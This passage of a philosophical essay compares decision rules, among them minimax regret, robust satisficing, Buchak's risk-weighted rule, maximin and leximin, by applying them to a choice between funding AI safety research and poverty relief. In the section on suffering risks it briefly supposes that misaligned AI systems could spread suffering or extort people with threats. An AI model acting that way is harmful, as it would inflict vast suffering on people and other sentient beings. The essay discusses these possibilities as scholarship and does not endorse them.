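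Greaves and colleagues think that people who appeal to ambiguity in favour of nets usually have this second attitude. The size of the extinction risk is extremely ambiguous whatever the donor does, and they see no particular reason to expect efforts to reduce the risk to make the value of the world more ambiguous rather than less. For the first donor, for example, the expected value of the world ranges over 19 units if she funds P and only 15.2 if she funds A.

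Greaves and colleagues had two objections to risk aversion about the difference one makes, and only one of them also applies to ambiguity aversion. Someone who dislikes ambiguity in her own impact never has to choose a stochastically dominated option, meaning one with a worse chance of a good result. But groups of such people can still do badly. Greaves and colleagues imagine Bussaba and Rochana, who can each bet on an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls or on one with an unknown mixture. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown one does as much good as saving 10.5.

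Suppose each of them thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. If α is above about 0.62, both choose the known urn. One ball is drawn from it, so exactly one of them wins and they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done 10.5 lives' worth of good for certain. Their uncertainty about the mixture cancels out, but neither takes this into account because each considers only her own bet. A donor who avoids an unproven safety project for the same reason may be ignoring other donors who are funding its rivals.

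### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed a rule that needs no probabilities but is less gloomy than maximin. An act's *regret* in a state is how far it falls short of the best act available in that state. In symbols, where b ranges over all the available acts:

regret(a, s) = the maximum of u(b, s) over all acts b, minus u(a, s)

*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the act with the smallest maximum regret. "Regret" here means a missed improvement, whether or not the donor expects to feel bad about it.

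In the grant example, A does one unit worse than P in state 1 (no catastrophe either way) and state 3 (catastrophe either way). In state 2, where only A averts the catastrophe, P does 99 units worse than A. The largest regret is 1 for A and 99 for P, so a donor using minimax regret chooses A, although outcome maximin selected P. State 3 hardly affects this choice because neither act can do much good in it.

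The economist Charles Manski has recommended minimax regret for public policy, for instance when a health agency must choose between treatments without clear evidence of which is better. He points out that the rule often leads the agency to give some patients one treatment and some the other. The donor can diversify in the same way. If A's benefit is proportional to the money it receives, she should give 99% of the money to A and 1% to P, which reduces the largest regret from 1 to 0.99. If A needs the whole sum to avert the catastrophe, any split fails in state 2, so she should give everything to A.

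Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it can be as extreme as maximin, but in the opposite direction. It selects A even if the chance of state 2 is one in a billion. If the list includes a state in which the grant saves the world, and none in which it does comparable damage, the rule selects A whenever V is more than twice b. Adding the state in which safety research causes a catastrophe raises A's largest regret to 101 and changes the choice to P, so a remote possibility can determine the choice here too.

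She can avoid some of this by applying the rule to expected utilities over a range of probabilities. For the donor who doubts the size of the danger, A falls short of P by at most 0.8 units, when the risk is 1%, and P falls short of A by at most 3, when the risk is 20%. For the donor who doubts the work, the figures are 1 and 3. Both donors therefore choose A, whereas they chose differently under maxmin expected utility. If the second donor chooses A and the research turns out to be useless, she gives up only the aid, but if she chooses P and the research would have worked, she misses a much larger gain.

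### How a rejected option changes the choice

Suppose somebody proposes a third grant, D, to speed up AI development. It is worth 250 in state 1, where the technology brings enormous wealth. In state 2 it is worth −60, because the catastrophe leaves a world worse than extinction, and in state 3 it is worth 0.

| State | A | P | D | Regret of A | Regret of P | Regret of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
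| 1. No catastrophe either way | 100 | 101 | 250 | 150 | 149 | 0 |
| 2. Catastrophe unless the grant funds A | 100 | 1 | −60 | 0 | 99 | 160 |
| 3. Catastrophe either way | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The largest regrets are now 150 for A, 149 for P and 160 for D. The donor rejects D, but adding it to the list has changed her choice from A to P. If D is withdrawn before she donates, she has to switch back to A.

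This violates contraction consistency, the condition that an acceptable option must remain acceptable when other options become unavailable. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes it as perhaps the most central condition in the general theory of choice. Outcome maximin and maxmin expected utility both satisfy it, because they score each act independently of the alternatives.

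A defender of minimax regret can reply that what we miss depends on what we could have had. If D was available and the world turned out to be safe, a donor who funded nets missed a chance to make everyone rich. But the donor misses that chance almost equally under A and P, with regrets of 150 and 149. That one-unit difference decides the choice, while A's 99-unit advantage over P in state 2 no longer counts. It is hard to see why a proposal the donor rejects should have this effect. It also creates a practical danger for foundations, because staff who draw up the shortlist could steer the board towards a favourite by adding an option the board will never fund.

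### The long-run effects of aid

So far, the good that aid does has been a fixed unit and the effect of AI work has been uncertain, which is how people usually compare the two causes. Trials can measure how many children mosquito nets save, but nobody can run a trial of preventing human extinction. Greaves and colleagues agree that estimates for work on AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war rely far more on guesswork. They make an exception for asteroids, where the evidence constrains the figures fairly well.

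But trials of nets measure children's health in the years after a family receives them, not how the nets affect the country's population, economy and politics over the following century, or how the rest of the world responds. If we count all of aid's consequences, most are unknown. Stewart gives the economist Angus Deaton's example of aid for schools and clinics that lets a despotic government spend more of its own money on its army.

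Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. Stewart illustrates it with a case that Andreas Mogensen has discussed, in which someone saves a child from drowning in the Danube and the child grows up to commit mass atrocities. That possibility alone needn't trouble a rescuer, since the child could equally well grow up to prevent atrocities, and the two possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves has argued that cases are harder when there may be systematic reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, with no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children's lives might lead parents to have smaller families, or it might increase the population. Faster economic growth might pay for better government and science, but also for more weapons. These effects don't cancel out, because they have different causes and there is no reason to think they are equal in size.

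In the grant example, suppose the side effects of aid could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by up to two percentage points. The expected utility of P then ranges from 89 to 93 instead of staying at 91. For the donor who doubts the AI work, the lowest expected utility is now 90 for A and 89 for P, so she switches to A. At a realistic scale, much smaller side effects can change the result. A $5.5 million grant for nets does more harm than good in expectation to people now alive if it raises the chance of extinction by more than one in eight million. No trial could detect an effect of that size in either direction.

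AI safety research might also hasten a catastrophe, so this doesn't make A the safer choice. Stewart mentions a similar doubt about slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives. When both grants have uncertain long-run effects, maxmin expected utility favours the one with the less bad worst case, but the donor has little evidence about which grant that is.

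Greaves thinks that the ambiguity about aid is at least as great as that about work on existential risk, and may well be greater. Mogensen concludes that if we are this uncertain about indirect effects, and may choose any act unless another has a higher expected utility under every reasonable probability distribution, then we lose the usual argument for ranking the most effective charities above the rest. A donor can still buy bed nets because she owes something to the child they would protect, but she can't justify the choice by claiming that the total effects of aid are well measured.

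### Looking for an act that is good enough

Researchers who advise governments on long-term problems often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*). Users of Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, often recommend it. They simulate many possible futures on a computer and compare how different plans perform.

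Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by David Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate, looking for a policy whose regret stayed low under all of them. The tax and subsidies together did better than the tax alone when, for instance, people differed in their preferences and could learn about a new technology by adopting it.

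Analysts also use the simulations to come up with new plans. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of new designs for a flood wall. But if analysts measure performance by regret, each new design can change how the old ones compare, as D did for the two grants. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to define what is good enough.

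They prefer to start from a set of probability distributions and count those under which an act has a satisfactory expected utility. They compare this to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The alternative is to count the distributions under which each act is the best, which resembles an ordinary election. In their example, 60% of voters want a mixture of taxes and subsidies, and 40% want taxes alone. If the ballot has two versions of the mixture, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax wins. With approval voting, those voters can support both mixtures.

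For the two donors in the grant example, the answer depends on what they consider good enough. The table gives the share of each donor's range in which each act reaches a given expected utility.

| What the donor doubts | Good enough | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 90 | 61% | 53% |
| Size of the risk | 98 | 8% | 11% |
| Effect of the work | 91 | 75% | 100% |
| Effect of the work | 92 | 50% | 0% |

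A donor who doubts the size of the danger chooses A if her standard is 90 and P if it is 98. If she instead doubts the work, a modest standard favours P, but aid can't reach a slightly higher one, so that standard favours A. Robust satisficing therefore doesn't always favour the more reliable option, because a high standard can lead someone to choose the act that has some chance of meeting it.

To say that an act is satisfactory in 61% of the range, we have to decide how much weight to give each part of the range. The table gives equal intervals equal weight, which looks a lot like assigning probabilities to probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad take this worry seriously, since robust satisficing is meant for people who can't justify any probabilities. They suggest that the weights needn't be probabilities if no single distribution in the set is the correct one, but they aren't sure how convincing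 this is. The reply fails if we count possible futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that robust satisficing cannot yet be defended by its practical record, because it is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of the decisions it was designed for. Tests so far have examined how people use and perceive the tools. A donor who chooses robust satisficing for extinction risk is therefore relying on its intuitive appeal.

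### Precaution without precise probabilities

The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent once we state it exactly. Defenders have answered that he assumed we can compare all the probabilities and all the values involved, while the principle is meant for cases in which we can't. Stewart drops those assumptions and proves that the inconsistency remains.

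On one version of the principle, we may not choose an act that is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, but if the two are equally likely to do so, we may choose either. Stewart shows that this conflicts with the requirement to make better outcomes more likely, other things being equal. Suppose two policies both have a 10% chance of ending in extinction. If we survive, the first probably leads to prosperity and the second probably leads to hardship. The principle permits either policy, but the requirement permits only the first. The conflict arises even if there are many other events whose probabilities we can't compare.

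A defender could drop the second part of the principle and use the other outcomes to break ties. Stewart accepts that supporters of precaution may not want that part, and proves a related result for a version without it. Even on its own, the first part is very demanding. In the grant example, the chance of catastrophe is 8% with A and 10% with P, so the donor may not choose P. She would have to give the same answer if the chances were 9.9999% and 10%, and if the money for nets could save a million children. When she suspects that the AI work might also make a catastrophe more likely, she can no longer say which grant is more dangerous, and the first part gives her no guidance.

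## When the worst outcome is mass suffering rather than extinction

The grant example scores human extinction at 0 and almost no outcome lower. But a world without people contains no human suffering, and a future in which billions of people live in constant pain for millions of years would surely be worse. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) imagines an asteroid we could deflect and argues that it isn't obvious we should, because future lives might contain so much suffering.

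### Suffering risks

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. Some would be side effects of large projects with other aims, much as factory farms today cause suffering while producing cheap meat. In other cases, powerful beings would inflict the harm on purpose, or natural processes would cause it without anyone intervening.

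Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* describes two ways advanced AI could bring about such a future. A system might create suffering as a means to some other goal, for example by running vast numbers of simulations of minds that can feel pain. Or AI systems might come into conflict with one another or with people, and one side might threaten to cause enormous suffering unless the other gave way. Nobody knows whether software can feel anything, and the simulations would be harmful only if it can. Threats could be harmful either way, because they could also be aimed at humans and animals, which can certainly feel.

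Althaus and Gloor (2019), in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, argue that people who discuss humanity's future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. Humanity could also survive and do badly, especially if people or misaligned AI systems spread suffering through space. Because few people work on preventing this, they think it could be a priority on many moral views. They recommend improving the quality of the future instead of only making sure there is one. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, thinks that settling space would probably increase total suffering, but he doesn't want to oppose people who dream of it. He recommends working to make such a future good if it happens.

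The case is strongest for those who think preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness, a view Magnus Vinding has defended in a book. If you think one unit of suffering is as bad as ten units of happiness are good, you should want humanity to continue only if you expect the future to contain more than ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering. With a ratio of a thousand to one, you would need to be far more optimistic. A donor who follows maximin doesn't need any such ratio, because she has to focus on mass suffering as soon as she accepts that it is possible and worse than extinction.

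### A fourth state in the grant example

The table below adds a state of mass suffering. Its value is −1,000 if the donor funds A (work against an AI catastrophe) and −999 if she funds P (poverty relief), because the aid still does one unit of good before the suffering begins. The table also adds a third grant, W, for safety work aimed specifically at this state. The new state's 1% probability is subtracted from state 1's and is invented, like the others.

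| State | Probability | A | P | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No catastrophe either way | 0.89 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 2. Extinction unless the grant funds A | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Extinction either way | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Mass suffering unless the grant funds W | 0.01 | −1,000 | −999 | 0 |

Maximin again selects P over A, since P's worst outcome is −999 and A's is −1,000. The donor would be buying mosquito nets because a few children would have some better years before a long period of mass suffering.

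W beats both, since its minimum is 0. It scores 0 in state 4 because it ensures that the AI system fails harmlessly, which Baumann calls a "benign" failure, but doesn't save humanity. W wins only because it always prevents the −1,000 outcome. If it could fail, however rarely, its minimum would drop to −1,000 and P would win again, just as residual risk defeated A. An act that always made state 4 even two units less bad would beat P, as the refuges did when they were certain to hold.

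Under expected utility, W scores 89, A 81 and P 80. If the donor gave nothing, the world would score 79, so W adds 10 units. If W worked only a fifth of the time, it would add 2, the same as A.

### When a worst-case rule prefers extinction

An act that made extinction certain would score 0 in every state, so maximin would rank it above both A and P. It would tie with W if W always worked and rank above W if W could fail. Someone who adopted maximin to protect humanity from the worst outcome might therefore find that the rule ranks extinction above survival, because only extinction is sure to prevent a future of mass suffering.

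Rawls's conditions for using maximin would rule out this result, because everyone's death isn't an acceptable minimum. So a Rawlsian has no worst-case argument for W here, unless W guarantees something better than extinction.

Expected utility can also count against survival if bad futures are likely enough. The table assumes that when A averts extinction in state 2, the future is good. Let x be the chance that it turns out to be one of mass suffering instead. Survival in that state is then worth

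(1 − x) × 100 − x × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100x

If x is above about 4.5%, P has the higher expected utility. If x is above about 9%, A does more harm than good. The donor therefore needs to consider what humanity would do if it survived, as well as whether it will survive.

### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches a similar result without anything as extreme as maximin. He considers a donor who can keep her money, give it to a Happy Future Fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Both charities are imaginary. His unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

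| Future | Utility | Probability if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable: as many people for as long | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures change in proportion. Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice because it adds about a billion years of very happy life, while saving a hundred children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

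Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule, with the risk function r(p) = p^k. At k = 1.5, the long happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, far below its probability, while the long miserable one gets about 15 in 100 million, slightly above its own. So the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Making survival more likely increases both weights, but it adds about three times as much weighted misery as weighted happiness. The rule therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation first and the Happy Future Fund last.

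Pettigrew states this result for k above 1.5, though it follows from his numbers once k exceeds about 1.41. That level of caution isn't extreme, since Buchak's limit for a reasonable person was about 2.5. In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher named Sheila enjoys each new species as much as the last. At k = 1.5, she would rather see 36 new species for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

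Pettigrew offers this argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He hopes nobody will redirect their giving because of it, and says he doesn't know what to conclude overall. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that one of the premises is false.

The result holds when he changes the probability of extinction and the size of the shift the donor can bring about, but it depends heavily on the odds of the two long futures. In his model the happy one is very unlikely, and a risk-avoidant chooser gives very little weight to unlikely good outcomes. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one were still a hundred times less likely, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice for any k below 3. The same would be true at every reasonable k if we kept his other numbers but cut the chance of the miserable future from one in ten million to one in a billion,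 because the mediocre futures would then outweigh the miserable one. A donor who is cautious about the state of the world is therefore committed to preferring extinction only if she also thinks a wonderful future is very unlikely.

### Replies

One could reject Buchak's rule, but Pettigrew uses the example of Sheila to show what we would lose by doing so. Suppose one nature reserve offers her 49 new bird species for certain, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. Choosing the first seems rational, though its expected utility is lower. A defender of survival could accept that judgement without accepting Pettigrew's conclusion, because Sheila's choice requires a k of only about 1.03, and anyone with a k between that and 1.41 can prefer both the 49 species and the Happy Future Fund.

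In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) find another odd consequence of the rule. In their example, our planet and a neighbouring one have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise will both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and each empty planet 0. With k = 2, the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If we wait, there is a 50% chance that we will be able to reach the other planet and prevent the gamble there as well as here. Yet dying out now scores −2 and waiting −15.5. Somebody who simply hated suffering would want to wait, since waiting might let her prevent more of it.

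We could instead dispute the value Pettigrew gives to the long futures. If art, science and philosophy are good in themselves, the happy future is worth more than the pleasure in it, while the miserable one may contain nothing bad in the same way. Tripling the value of the happy future reverses the result at k = 1.5, but even multiplying it by eight doesn't at k = 1.6. We might also hold that it is good for intelligent beings to exist whatever happens to them. Pettigrew doubts this because he thinks we value humanity for what it could do, and in the miserable future humanity never does those things. Counting animals and AI systems makes no difference if it scales every future up equally, but it strengthens the case for extinction if the additional minds would exist only in the long futures.

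A third kind of reply concerns other people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew adapts Buchak's principle of choosing cautiously for other people. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. The leader can't consult the others but knows that three of them would want to turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should do so. He concludes that when our choices could harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk into one risk function and give the cautious ones extra weight. Since most people are cautious, everyone might then have reason to support the Quiet End Foundation.

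Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would want the leader to turn back, but they attribute this to a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. Their explanation also covers a patient who has agreed to a risky operation, where we think the surgeon may go ahead without finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

They add that the proposal breaks down when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. She could instead wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The proposal implies that she should have made the other choice whichever child she has, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's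 love of risk favours the gamble.

Mogensen thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means evaluating each person's prospects as that person would. Pettigrew instead applies one combined attitude to the total welfare of the world. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, and Mogensen's can't be applied to the prospects of people who might never exist, because he thinks a person who doesn't exist has no level of welfare. On his view, respect for future people's caution is largely irrelevant to decisions about the long-run future.

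Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that a donor who fears a miserable future should work against what would make it miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If she can reduce the probability of a miserable future by the same amount either way, then whatever her attitude to risk, it is better to replace that future with a mediocre or happy one than with extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be peaceful. A voluntary end would require everyone's cooperation, and any other attempt would probably involve violence and leave survivors with worse prospects.

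Pettigrew considers a version of his model in which both charities also improve the odds of good futures. At k = 1.5 the Happy Future Fund quickly overtakes the other charity, but at k = 2 it stays behind even after a large improvement in those odds. This doesn't answer Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, because his donor still can't give to a charity that works only on the quality of the future, which would free her from having to choose between a longer future and none.

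### How tractable worst-case AI safety is

Grant W is an example of what Baumann calls worst-case AI safety, technical work to keep advanced AI from causing mass suffering. Besides making failures harmless, researchers might give a system a *surrogate goal*, an otherwise unimportant objective, so that anyone trying to extort the system would threaten that objective instead of threatening to hurt people.

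Baumann thinks this work may be somewhat more tractable than alignment, because preventing specific outcomes is less ambitious than getting AI systems to pursue human values, which may be complex and hard to specify. He doesn't know how large the difference is. The main difficulty might be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced system will behave, which is a problem for both kinds of work.

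He is more confident that the work will stay neglected. Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that do what their users want, but little reason to pay for precautions against remote disasters. A participant who signs as OscarD makes a similar point in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion. He suggests that more people will support preventing extinction than changing the long-run direction of civilisation, so preventing extinction will be more tractable and changing civilisation's direction more neglected. He asks whether tractability or neglectedness matters more, which a donor choosing between A and W also has to decide.

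It is also unclear how much A and W differ. Baumann says it would be a striking coincidence if alignment research were also the best way to reduce suffering risks. A commenter on his article replied that search engines use the same algorithms for very different queries, so one method might well serve both aims. Another commenter worried about near misses, in which researchers give a system almost human values but get a crucial part wrong. Such a system might keep people alive in terrible conditions, whereas one indifferent to them might just kill them. Baumann isn't convinced that alignment work makes this more likely. If it did, the donor would have to add a state in which mass suffering occurs only if she funds A.

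The obvious objection to W is that such futures are extremely improbable. A ruler or machine with total control over people's lives would gain little by making them miserable, and could perhaps make them content just as easily. This is a good reason to doubt futures of deliberate cruelty, but a weaker reason to doubt futures of unintended suffering. Pettigrew points out that the welfare of livestock has plummeted over the past few centuries while their numbers have grown enormously, and farmers didn't do this to make animals suffer.

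If state 4 in the grant example had a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, a version of W that always worked would add only 1 unit in expectation, the same as P and half as much as A. The argument for W then depends on how much worse than extinction the suffering would be. If we changed −1,000 to −1,000,000, W would again be far ahead, and the donor would have to decide how far to trust very small probabilities of very large harms, as she does with Bostrom's 10^16 future lives.

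### Lives that are already this bad

People in Pettigrew's long miserable future live in "unremitting pain and suffering", and he assumes that some lives contain so much pain that they aren't worth living. Some people alive today may already have lives like that, or at least months or years like that, such as someone dying of cancer in a village with no morphine, or a small child who is ill and in pain throughout a short life. It is hard to see how a future dystopia could be much worse for the person living in it.

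Most extremely poor people aren't in this position. Living on less than $3 a day makes a life harder and often shorter, but it doesn't necessarily make it worse than no life at all, and charities that save poor children assume that it doesn't. Mosquito nets mostly prevent early deaths, so a donor who wanted to help those with the most terrible lives might do better to fund pain relief, and she could find people who need it without relying on a forecast.

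State 4 is so much worse than the present because far more people suffer, and the suffering lasts far longer. If we add up lives, as in the table's utilities, a trillion lives of agony are vastly worse than a million. But the worst-off person may be about as badly off in state 1 as in state 4. Outcome maximin can't take this into account, because it compares only whole worlds.

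## The difference principle: comparing people instead of outcomes

Someone who applies the difference principle judges the inequalities within a society by how the people at the bottom fare, rather than ranking whole worlds. Rawls makes this one part of his second principle of justice. The other part requires that everyone have a fair chance of getting the jobs and offices that carry greater rewards. His first principle, which gives everybody the same basic liberties, takes priority. Once a society can secure those liberties, it may not trade them for higher incomes, even if the gains would go to the poor.

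### What the principle ranks

The things being compared are alternative versions of what Rawls calls the *basic structure* of society. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) quotes his definition, which is roughly the way the major institutions distribute rights and duties and divide the gains from cooperation. The comparison has four steps:

1. Consider only basic structures that secure equal liberties and fair opportunity.
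2. Divide the members of each society into groups by income and wealth, and imagine a representative member of each group.
3. Estimate the *primary goods* that this person can expect over a lifetime. These are things a rational person wants whatever else he wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Since everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, the groups differ mainly in money and authority.
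4. Choose the structure under which the lowest group can expect the most.

Rawls gives the example of people born into the class of entrepreneurs, who start with better prospects than those born into the class of unskilled workers. He would allow this inequality only if reducing it would make the workers even worse off, perhaps because entrepreneurs who expected smaller rewards would innovate less. He doesn't claim that this is true of any actual economy.

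If we treat the three people in Harsanyi's example as three classes, the difference principle favours (20, 25, 30) over (10, 50, 60), as maximin did. It also favours (20, 25, 30) over an equal society of (15, 15, 15), so it doesn't demand equality.

### How it differs from outcome maximin

Outcome maximin compares possible worlds, while the difference principle compares positions within a society. Under the difference principle, the unit of good from P (poverty relief) in the grant example therefore counts only if it goes to the worst-off people.

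Rawls also meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for judging each allocation separately, as Arrow (1973) points out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. Rawls contrasts his subject with *allocative justice*, where somebody divides a fixed stock of goods among particular people with known needs, who did not cooperate to produce them. He thinks it natural in that case to share by need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. A donor with $5.5 million is in much the same situation, unless she believes she and the recipients belong to a single scheme of cooperation. So Rawls's account gives her more reason to consider expected utility than to consider the difference principle.

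The difference principle ranks what people can expect under lasting institutions. It isn't a rule for one-off gambles, such as whether to spend a sum of money on a 2% chance of averting a disaster. Rawls avoided calling it "maximin" because economists already used that name for a rule about choice under uncertainty, and he didn't want readers to think that his case depended on extreme aversion to risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the two "very different things" and sets out to defend the principle without using the rule.

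Rawls has a separate principle that fits catastrophes better. Where an issue affects everyone and its distributive effects are irrelevant, he would rank institutions by how well they advance the common interest. His examples include public safety, public health and national defence in a just war. The rich may benefit more from safety because they have more to lose, but he would ignore this if the existing inequalities were just. A government in a just society could therefore pay for AI safety without showing that the work especially helped the poor. That argument is much weaker where the inequalities are unjust, as most Rawlsians would say they are in existing societies.

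### Principles for institutions and principles for donors

Rawls lists several natural duties for individuals. One is to help people who are in need or jeopardy, if we can do so without excessive risk or loss to ourselves. Another is to support just institutions, and to help create them where they don't exist, if this doesn't require too much sacrifice. Greater sacrifices are admirable but optional. *Institutions and Social Justice* describes the resulting division of labour between institutions and individuals, whose main duty is to comply with just institutions and support them, and who aren't themselves responsible for reducing inequality.

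These duties don't rank the two grants. A child without a mosquito net is in need, and if the forecasts of AI catastrophe are anywhere near right, everyone is in jeopardy.

Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, uses *dualism* for the view that designing institutions and living one's own life require different kinds of fundamental principle. Its critics, called monists, include Liam Murphy and G. A. Cohen. Cohen (1997), in *Where the action is*, argues that principles of distributive justice also apply to the choices the law leaves open to us. One of his arguments, as Johannsen explains it, starts from the fact that Rawls sometimes counts the family as part of the basic structure, although the law doesn't create most family customs. Those customs exist only because people keep choosing to behave in certain ways. If the customs can be unjust, it is hard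 to exempt the choices that make them up from principles of justice.

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, accepts that leaving justice to institutions is often practical because it reduces the burden on each of us, but he denies that this gives institutions their own fundamental principles. Rawls's defenders can answer with his remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, that the correct principle for anything "depends on the nature of that thing". Even within the law, they disagree about how far the difference principle reaches. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of property and contract law but not to all of tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm.

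Murphy's argument applies more directly to a donor than Cohen's argument about the family, because a single grant doesn't sustain a custom. If institutions matter because of what they do for people, and they are failing the poorest, the donor has the same reason to help them that the institutions have. But even if Murphy is right, the donor has only an aim, to benefit the worst off, and still has to work out how to apply it to a grant that might avert a catastrophe.

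### Ten lives

To apply the difference principle here, we have to depart from Rawls in two ways. First, we can measure lifetime welfare instead of primary goods, with one unit standing for roughly one good year. Rawls sets health care aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs are within the normal range, so his theory hardly covers a small child who dies of malaria. Second, we can compare individuals rather than representative members of groups.

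Imagine a world of ten people. One is a child who will die at the age of two unless she gets aid, which would raise her lifetime welfare to 20 units. Two are poor adults whose lives will also contain 20 units. The other seven, including a second small child, are secure and will reach 80. A catastrophe cuts everyone's life short, and it comes too soon for the aid to do any good.

| Future | Lifetime welfare, lowest first | Lowest | Total |
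|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, no aid | 2, 20, 20, then seven at 80 | 2 | 602 |
| No catastrophe, aid | 20, 20, 20, then seven at 80 | 20 | 620 |
| Catastrophe | 2, 2, 10, 10, then six at 40 | 2 | 264 |

Suppose first that no catastrophe is coming. A grant to A (work against an AI catastrophe) then changes nothing, as the first row shows, and a grant to P (aid) produces the second row. The worst-off person's life has 2 units under A and 20 under P, so maximin over people selects P.

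Now suppose that the catastrophe is certain unless the donor funds A. A again produces the first row, but P produces the third. The lowest life has 2 units in both, so maximin ranks the grants equally. This is strange, because the catastrophe destroys more than half of the world's welfare. Earlier aid wouldn't have broken the tie. Even if a net had given the first child three more years, the second would still have died at two.

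The grants tie because someone is already at the lowest level. The catastrophe puts a second child there and takes 10 units from each of the poor adults and 40 from each of six others, but it doesn't make the lowest life any worse. Under strict maximin, the number of people at the bottom doesn't affect the ranking. Even if the catastrophe killed all ten people at the age of two, that world would still rank equally with the first row.

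At a realistic scale, strict maximin gives no reason to fund aid either. A grant for nets might save a thousand children, but others would still die just as young, and some babies would die within hours of birth, so the worst life in the world would be no better than before. A donor who looked only at that life would be indifferent between funding the nets, funding the AI research and keeping her money.

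### Breaking the tie

*Leximin* fixes part of this. If the worst-off people in two distributions are equally badly off, we compare the second worst off, then the third, until we find a difference. If the catastrophe is certain to happen unless prevented, the second-lowest life has 20 units under A and only 2 under P, so leximin selects A. If no catastrophe is coming, leximin selects P, as maximin does. If the catastrophe is merely possible, the donor must also decide whether to compare people's prospects or their eventual fates.

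The number of people matters under leximin only in a limited way. If two distributions have the same lowest level, the one with fewer people at that level is better. But when we compare people from the worst-off upward, the first difference decides the ranking, and nothing above it counts. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* gives the example of (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Maximin ranks these equally, while leximin favours the first because the second-worst-off person has 6 instead of 5, even though the best-off person has 49 fewer units.

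The same thing could happen to the ten people. Suppose the aid gives the first child one extra year before the catastrophe, and the second child dies at three instead of two. The third row becomes 3, 3, 10, 10, then six at 40. Its lowest life is now better than the lowest under A, so both maximin and leximin select P. The first child gains one unit, and the other nine people lose 337 between them. With eight billion people this case is unlikely, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill newborn babies. Still, leximin selected prevention in the original example only because the lowest life was equally bad under both grants. If that life had been even slightly better under P, leximin would have selected aid.

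Rawls describes a version of leximin, which he calls the lexical difference principle, but doubts that we will need it. He thinks that when the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to improve the position of the worst off as well. That is plausible for workers and entrepreneurs, because a government can tax the entrepreneurs to help the workers, but no later gain can help a child who has died at two.

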